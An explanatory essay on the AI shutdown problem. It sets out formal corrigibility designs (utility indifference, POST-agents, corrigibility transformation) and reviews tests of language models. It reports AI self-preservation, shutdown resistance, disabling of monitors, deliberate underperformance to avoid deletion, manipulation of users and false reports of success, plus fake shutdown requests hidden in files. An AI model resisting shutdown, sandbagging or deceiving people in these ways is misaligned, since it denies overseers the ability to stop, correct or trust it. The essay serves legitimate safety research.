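Here $v$ is the value of the obstructing action if nobody presses the button (80), $\chi$ is the loss (5), $p$ is the chance that nobody presses it if the agent leaves it alone (0.5), and $\delta$ is how much obstruction raises that chance (0.4). The threshold is 80 − 6.25 = 73.75. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which $c$ is high enough that the agent prefers to provoke a press. In this example, that happens when $c$ is above 86.25.

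Between the two thresholds the agent leaves the button alone, but this range narrows as manipulation gets easier. If each kind of manipulation lowered satisfaction by only 1, $c$ would have to lie between 82.75 and 85.25. If manipulation didn't lower satisfaction at all, $c$ would have to be exactly 85, which is what the agent expects to get if nobody presses the button.

That figure changes as the agent learns. Before the first protest, each drug was worth 70, so a programmer might have set $c$ to 70. After the protest, stimulants are worth 85, so a payoff of 70 is too low to keep the agent from obstructing the button. Soares and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery.

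### Utility indifference

Armstrong's technique of utility indifference recalculates the payoff automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives $U_S + f(a)$ after a press, where $a$ is its first action and

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second cancels the utility it expects from $U_S$, so it has no reason to seek a press either.

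Let $U_S$ be 10 if the drug agent shuts down after a press and 0 if it carries on. Then $f$ is 85 − 10 = 75. When people press, shutting down is worth 10 + 75 = 85 and carrying on is worth 0 + 75 = 75, so the agent shuts down even though it still believes that stimulants are good for people. Since it expects 85 whether or not people press, obstructing the button or provoking a press would only reduce its score to 80. As calculated in an earlier section, obedience would have to be worth more than 75 to this agent, and $f$ supplies this amount without anybody having to work it out beforehand.

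The first defect appears when the agent builds something. Suppose it builds automatic drug dispensers, and giving them a stop function would lower satisfaction by 0.01. Without that function, the dispensers would keep running after the button is pressed, which $U_S$ scores at −1,000. The compensation $f$ then rises to 1,085, bringing the agent's total back to 85. With the stop function, its total is 84.99, so it leaves the function out. By Theorem 6, the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however low the $U_S$ score. The design therefore fails the requirement that any successors also obey shutdown commands.

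Soares and colleagues expect the agent's carelessness about its successors to be hard to fix, because it comes from the same compensation that makes the agent indifferent to shutdown. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

The agent also tries to manage the news, that is, to arrange for good signs without improving the outcome. It does this because, before it knows whether the button will be pressed, it acts as though the button certainly won't be. Soares and colleagues imagine a fair coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. Because the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, it values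 building the arm at 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

The drug agent can do the same. There is a 25% chance that stimulants are the wrong drug and worth only 40. If the agent gets the button pressed in exactly those cases, its expected score rises from 85 to 100. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive whenever the results were disappointing, so that people would press the button.

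The incentive reverses if people press the button in response to good news. Suppose they would press it only if stimulants turned out to be the right drug, because that is when use would spread fastest. The button would then stay unpressed only when stimulants are the wrong drug, so the agent would expect just 40. It would accept a loss of up to 45 to change how people react. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown can still have a strong reason to alter its programmers. Soares and colleagues suggest that it might help if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause rather than what they are correlated with, but they leave this to later work.

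Designers also have to define what counts as shutting down. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it abandoned its machinery at once, but dismantling everything first might keep part of the agent running for days. If the drug agent stopped supplying opiates overnight, many people would go into withdrawal, but reducing the doses gradually would mean drugging them for weeks more.

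### Putting obedience above the task

A designer could instead make obedience matter more than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this by having the agent maximise a weighted sum of five utility functions. The weights differ by enough that the task can never outweigh the safety functions ranked above it. The weights here are illustrative and satisfy Nayebi's conditions for the drug agent, assuming that an irreversible action scores at most −0.5 for impact.

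| What the function measures | Possible scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for permission | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 1,000 |
| Keeping the off-switch usable | 0 if nothing changes, down to −1 | 700 |
| Telling the truth | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 600 |
| Avoiding large or irreversible effects | 0 for no effect, down to −1 | 500 |
| Doing the task | −100 to 100 | 1 |

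If the agent gives people stimulants without waiting for permission, it loses 2,000 on the first function. It could gain at most 1,900, made up of 1,200 on truthfulness, 500 on impact and 200 on the task. So it proposes stimulants and waits, and when people refuse, it stops. Nayebi proves that waiting for permission is the best policy in a one-round version of the off-switch game, even if each side has information the other lacks. The result also holds if people make mistakes, because the agent doesn't weigh how reliable they are.

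Waiting for approval protects people only if they understand what they are approving. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that they refuse whenever they expect the action to be worse than shutdown. The truthfulness function is of limited help here because it covers only what the agent says, so an agent that says nothing about side effects still gets the maximum score. In the one-round game, the agent also has no chance to drug people before they decide. An agent that always waits for permission also takes up a great deal of people's time.

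In practice, developers would have to train a machine to estimate these scores, and the estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\right)$$

The $\Delta$s are safety margins that depend on the weights, $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ is the largest error in its estimate of the total score. The weights in the table give margins of 100, 500 and 50, so the first bracket is 0.032. If the agent plans perfectly and its estimate is always within a quarter of a point, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%. That accuracy is a demanding standard when total scores can differ by 4,600 points. If the estimate can be wrong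 by eight points, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents with the same five functions. As printed, the extended theorem applies only to very short-sighted agents, because it requires every margin to exceed a bound on what later rounds could be worth. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the bound is more than 8γ/(1−γ) times that weight, where γ is how much the agent values each round relative to the one before, so γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that attackers might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is much easier.

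### No preference about how long to run

The 2015 theorems concern expected utility maximisers. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, those that have consistent preferences and think at least one step ahead. According to the first, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind manipulating the button for its own sake.

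The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in a run, which can be short or long. For runs of equal length, it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal in value. It can then consider the two runs equal in at most six of these pairs, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

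By the third theorem, an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. A more patient agent will give up more to do this. Since most useful work takes patience, designers face a trade-off between making an agent useful and keeping it from interfering with the button.

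Thornley proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it can lack a preference between two options even after one of them is improved. For example, somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they considered pistachio and plain mint exactly equal, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

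Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters before it shuts down. Such an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is, so it behaves as if nothing it did could affect when it shuts down.

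Suppose the drug agent ends up with a total of 10 if people shut it down early and 85 if it runs to the end. Disabling the switch lowers either total by 5 but makes early shutdown much less likely:

| | Total if shut down early | Total if it runs to the end | Chance of early shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 85 | 90% | 17.5 |
| Disable the switch | 5 | 80 | 10% | 72.5 |

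An ordinary expected utility maximiser disables the switch, because doing so has an expected utility of 72.5, compared with 17.5 for leaving it alone. A POST-agent compares only runs of the same length. Leaving the switch alone is better by 5 whether the run is short or long, so the agent leaves it alone. The main attraction of the proposal is that it works without the designers having to correct the agent's view of satisfaction.

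The argument works only if resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off for some run lengths and better off for none. Thornley expects this to be true nearly always, because resistance takes time and energy that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. One exception is an agent that survives its resistance and takes this as evidence that it is powerful. If the drug agent expected 95 instead of 80 from a long run after disabling the switch, disabling it would be worse for short runs and better for long ones, and the proof would no longer apply. Thornley thinks such an agent would put so little effort into resisting that it would rarely succeed.

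An agent may also block its shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only button. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut it down. This works for the factory but is less reassuring for the drug agent, which wants to drug everyone, including anyone who might use those other ways. People who were content with their stimulants might stop trying to shut it down, even though the agent wouldn't be drugging them to protect itself.

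Thornley's training method lowers an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent therefore learns to vary the length at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this work on reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Thorstad reports that agents on small grids learned to choose each length almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

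Thorstad argues that this measure of success leaves out a serious loss. In one grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it enough time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a POST-agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and would do so even if the extra steps gave access to a thousand coins. Thorstad compares this to reasoning that you shouldn't pay tax because you will be richer without paying, whether or not you go to prison. That argument ignores how not paying affects whether you go to prison.

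This loss affects well-designed agents as well as faulty ones, because people often want a machine to put effort into staying operational. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that a POST-agent may give full weight to a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command, which can also make it perform worse.

### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to convert almost any goal into one that makes an agent accept shutdown and other changes, without reducing its performance before people request a change. The design first lets the agent refuse any change without penalty, so it has no reason to disable switches or deceive anyone.

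The second step is to remove the reason to refuse. The designers score each action by what it would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused all changes, even if the agent accepts them. They then add a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $a$ is an action. The subscript on $a$ is 0 if the agent refuses changes and 1 if it accepts them. $Q$ is the long-run value of the action under the original goal, and the last term adds δ only if the agent accepts. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses and cares about nothing after that, so it doesn't mind losing its future.

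Suppose people are certain to shut the drug agent down unless it prevents them, and δ is 1.

| | Value under the original goal | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Give stimulants and refuse shutdown | 85 | 85 |
| Disable the switch, then refuse | 80 | 80 |
| Disable the switch, then accept | 80 | 81 |
| Give stimulants and accept shutdown | 10 | 86 |

The last option, previously the worst, is now the best, so the agent shuts down when people press the switch. It has no reason to provoke them into pressing it, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not anyone asks it to. Since every action's score rises by the same amount, the agent gives people the same drugs as before until somebody stops it.

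The proof covers any goal that places no value of its own on which goal the agent has. But if the agent can block requests without giving anything up, the new score doesn't discourage it, so designers need to make sure that tampering always requires the agent to give up at least a little. They also add a large penalty for creating successors that resist correction, which assumes that they can recognise the actions that do this. The paper offers no general way to recognise them, and suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on such a goal. It also acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of its work, as the drug agent might, or do great harm before anybody objects.

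In a grid experiment, agents had to accept one kind of shutdown request and block another that came through an unauthorised channel. Agents trained with the new score usually did both. Agents trained in the standard way, rewarded for accepting changes, or hard-coded to accept them almost never did both. A second experiment gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When the researchers told the models how to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the researchers described the transformed goal to them instead, the rate fell to 1%, although the models still cheated about 92% of the time. The models thus kept the faulty goal but mostly stopped protecting themselves, which is the intended effect. The researchers only described the transformed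 goal in a prompt, so the result doesn't show what training on it would do to a language model.

### Keeping uncertainty as one part of a design

None of these methods gives an agent a reason to find out what people want before people object. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes the strongest current case for keeping uncertainty in the design, arguing that a safe agent needs all three features named in its title.

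The first is uncertainty about people's preferences, for the reasons seen in the off-switch game. The agent must also allow for gaps in those preferences. Suppose somebody can't say whether contentment is better than elation, but a questionnaire forces them to choose. They may pick contentment on Monday and elation on Tuesday. A machine that assumes complete preferences will treat the inconsistency as a mistake, which gives it more reason to override the person. Developers often train language models on forced choices like these.

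The third requirement is that obeying a shutdown command must rank above every task. The paper first tries a fixed bonus for doing what people have asked, whether that is to shut down or to stay on. For the drug agent, the bonus would have to be more than 75 for one decision and more than 750 for ten such decisions taken together. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but it would make every obedient action infinitely good, so the agent couldn't choose between tasks. The solution is to score each action with two numbers:

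$$[\text{whether the agent does as people have asked},\ \text{value of the task}]$$

The agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break a tie. No amount of success at the task can then make up for disobedience, which is what "non-Archimedean" means here. The paper recommends building in the first number, because an agent that had to learn it from examples could easily get it wrong. For instance, if the examples didn't record what people had asked for, the agent would learn to prefer shutting down or staying on, whichever was more common.

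Uncertainty affects only the second number. One version of the drug agent gives "leave people alone" a probability of 1% and thinks people err 5% of the time. In the off-switch game it overrode them, because it would tolerate an error rate of only 1.5%. Under the combined design it stops as soon as they tell it to. If nobody has given an order, its uncertainty still determines whether it asks before acting, and with these numbers it doesn't ask. A better prior would still make the agent safer, but people could stop it even if the prior was bad.

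This assumes that people don't make mistakes about shutdown orders, which the paper defends by arguing that such orders are simple. The agent will obey a mistaken order too, so something else has to make stopping safe, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot switches off. The model also takes the order as given, so the agent cannot sedate people before they say "stop" or persuade them not to say it. The paper acknowledges that an agent that plans ahead may give up something now to manipulate the button later. It leaves this problem and how to build such a system to future work.

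Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Whether the problem is too strict

Most of these designs try to make an agent accept shutdown in every situation. Thorstad argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, requires only that the agent shut down when asked, and not prevent the request, in situations where its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. Resistance in other situations may not matter much.

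Thorstad doubts that the existing theorems show that this narrower problem is hard. Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to because the command changes its preference. An agent that cares about human preferences could similarly want to keep running until people ask it to stop. It would then care whether it had obeyed them, so Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't mind manipulating the button would be false.

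Thorstad also criticises a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad replies that an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. If agents generalise in this way, they could also learn to honour shutdown requests in new situations.

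These are good reasons not to assume that every capable agent will resist shutdown, and they matter for deciding how much performance to give up for safety. But they don't help with the satisfaction agent. If it plans to drug everybody permanently, it fails even the narrower test, because a request to stop doesn't change its preferences. The narrower problem also doesn't specify who decides whether the circumstances are catastrophic, and if the satisfaction agent decides, it will conclude that everything is going well.

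## What tests of language models show

According to the satisfaction agent example, a system rewarded for satisfying people will find unwanted ways to do it and will resist anyone who tries to stop it. Researchers have tested these two claims separately on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to give answers that earn high scores, called rewards. They don't write a utility function or a prior into it. The rewards shape the model, but the finished model may not pursue anything like them. Tests can show how a model behaves, but not what probability it gives to each candidate goal, so they can't directly check the calculations in the earlier sections.

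### Training on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

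Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and the rollback took about a day.

The programmers in the 2015 example were counting on a correction like this. The correction worked because OpenAI could replace the model from outside, whatever the model had learned. The episode therefore supports the first claim and has no bearing on the second. It is also weak evidence about user ratings, because the update changed several things at once.

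In a cleaner comparison at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot replies users would give a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji). They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward, and tested each on at least a million real prompts. Users gave 9.7% more Love reactions to the version with a weight of 0.1, and 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3, than to the version with a weight of zero. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and heavy optimisation could make it end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

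Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found much worse behaviour when they trained models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training. When only 2% of users rewarded this, it learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

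Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it instead learned to talk them out of booking. This resembles the happiness-maximising AI that moved on to a new drug after each ban, although here the loophole emerged through training, and the model need not have planned anything.

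The simulated users were language models, and Williams and colleagues accept that these users' feedback was not always realistic. They didn't run the tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons.

### How approval training increases flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is

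$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})\,e^{k\,r(\text{answer})}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $k$ is how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting it. After training, the model will agree about 40% of the time if $k$ is 1 and about 83% if $k$ is 3. If correcting the mistake earns more, the model will agree less often after training.

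The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the model before training as the prior. A model that never agreed with the mistake before training would never agree with it afterwards. The amount of flattery therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as the ratings.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after every stage of training, to measure how much each stage contributed. Before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

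Human preferences for agreeable answers also vary. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users of a public chatbot-comparison site made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, the difference was about −2 points. They also found that 14 finished models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came just before the question.

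These results count against the idea that approval training is the main source of flattery in language models. They don't contradict the experiments by Meta or by Williams and colleagues, which used ratings from real or simulated users as a direct reward. Together the studies support a limited version of the first claim: optimising a measure of approval can produce approval in ways the designers didn't want. None of them tests an agent that is uncertain about its goal, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the case for utility uncertainty.

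### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

In one of the best-known shutdown tests, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

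These models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When they were given one, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its rate to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. Their measure was stricter, since anything other than immediate compliance counted as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

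| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures without a warning and in 89% of the failures with one, which were fewer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they note that even in their own version of the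 test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well.

A commenter on their post objects that this explanation is not an alternative to the theory, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning as the theory predicts and needs no separate goal of survival. One of the authors replies that a goal set by the prompt is much less worrying than one the model keeps across tasks, because the prompt can also include an instruction to put shutdown first.

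Both are partly right. The coffee robot's utility function also had no term for survival, so evidence that a model was only trying to finish its task fits the theory well. But the robot would have disabled its off switch regardless of what it was told about priorities, while adding one instruction changed most of these models' behaviour almost completely. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal that gives no weight to compliance.

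The test provides little evidence about whether uncertainty makes an agent defer. In the off-switch game, the human sees what the robot proposes to do and presses the switch because that action is harmful. Here the shutdown was scheduled to happen when the model asked for another problem, so it gave the model no reason to think it was doing anything wrong.

### Stopping newer models in the middle of a task

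In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work. Two sets of recordings came from standard benchmarks and a third from real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on the benchmarks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of cases on each set, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% on one.

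Models gave various reasons for not complying. On the benchmark with the most failures, models called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant replies and put the task first in 22%. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. Some of these may have been mistakes about the procedure, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant replies in those sessions the model agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing. Models complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if they resisted mainly in order to finish it.

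Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without signatures. On one, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. In another test, they hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. The right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

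This is the closest the tests come to the theory of fallible signals. A robot in the off-switch game has less reason to defer if the signal to stop might be wrong, and most of these models complied less when they couldn't check who had sent it. But the results match the theory only in the direction of the change, since a model might ignore unsigned requests simply because its developers trained it to distrust instructions from strangers.

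The tests also do not cover manipulation, the behaviour that worries theorists most. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, whereas the satisfaction agent resists because of a goal that its programmers can no longer change.

### When people leave the decision to the model

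Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much higher rates in a different kind of test. A simulated human gave an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. Most scenarios combined several pressures on the agent to resist, for example by making the deletion permanent and having nobody review the result. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, the agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4% of cases, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the human didn't get the outcome they needed.

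Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply in at most 1.1% of Biyani and colleagues' tests with signatures. The two studies differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that Biyani and colleagues gave models an order, while Zhang and colleagues let them choose. A model that obeys a clear command to stop may still choose to continue when asked to decide.

Zhang and colleagues also define self-preservation broadly, to include protesting before complying and handing the decision back to the human. Handing the decision back accounted for 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases. They count it as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though they accept that it can be reasonable. A deferring robot in the off-switch game does the same thing, so Haiku's overall rate of 61% overstates how often it resisted human control.

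These scenarios help separate the competing explanations. In cases of self-preservation, agents cited their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the cases that cited the agent's fate and those that cited the task responded to different changes. When the agent faced restrictions instead of deletion, cases that cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all runs, while cases that cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the cases that cited the task and left the others unchanged.

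Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in their consequences. In one pair, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion and in 5% when it wouldn't, which looks like self-preservation. In another pair, a coding agent asked to uninstall itself resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%).

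Other evidence for self-preservation has similar complications. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models judged a proposed replacement inconsistently, favouring whichever system they had been told they were, especially if the newer one was only slightly better. But the study measured only the models' stated choices. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), considers an earlier test of 16 models in acute crises, where a model could keep its goal only by taking a harmful action. It concludes that the evidence doesn't yet show whether the models had a strategy of self-preservation or the scenario's design triggered simpler behaviour.

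The shutdown tests support one premise of the theoretical argument, since some systems resist being stopped although nobody deliberately gave them a goal of survival. They also support Thorstad's objection that such resistance is far from universal. They don't test Theorem 1 or the problem of fully updated deference, because nobody measured what the models believed about people's preferences or how those beliefs changed. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges a related limit. Its argument applies to agents that treat their goal as settled, and how common such agents are in practice is contested.

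### An assistant that is unsure of its goal

The Minecraft assistant described earlier, *AssistanceZero*, is much closer to the theory, because it plans with explicit probabilities over its user's goals. But the experiments measured how well it helped people build and didn't include an off-switch that it could disable, so they provide no evidence about shutdown.

To test whether uncertainty produces deference, researchers would need to add a switch and also include goals under which keeping the assistant on would make things worse. Every goal on the assistant's list is a building, and the assistant can always wait without placing a block. If waiting does no harm, staying on is never worse than permanent shutdown under any of those goals. The theory then predicts that shutdown can at best tie with staying on, as it did for the two-drug agent.

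### Rules that ask for obedience

Developers of language models also ask their models directly to accept being stopped, rather than relying only on the models' uncertainty about what people want. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct them, even when they disagree, though they may say so. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, asks its models to accept shutdown whatever their own judgement.

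A robot that defers only out of doubt may refuse to stop once it is certain or thinks the human is mistaken. These rules are meant for those cases. A model that followed them would stop even if it were sure that stopping was wrong, much like the formal designs that rank obedience above the task. The rules would also apply to the satisfaction agent, since they don't depend on it doubting that drugs are good for people.

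A written rule to accept shutdown comes with no mathematical guarantee that a model will follow it. Developers have to train the model to follow the rule, and can check the result only by testing. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates of self-preservation and Claude Opus 5.5 one of the lowest, although both come from Anthropic. The rule also has to specify whose orders count, because a model trained to stop whenever it reads a request to stop will obey anyone who can put that request in a file.
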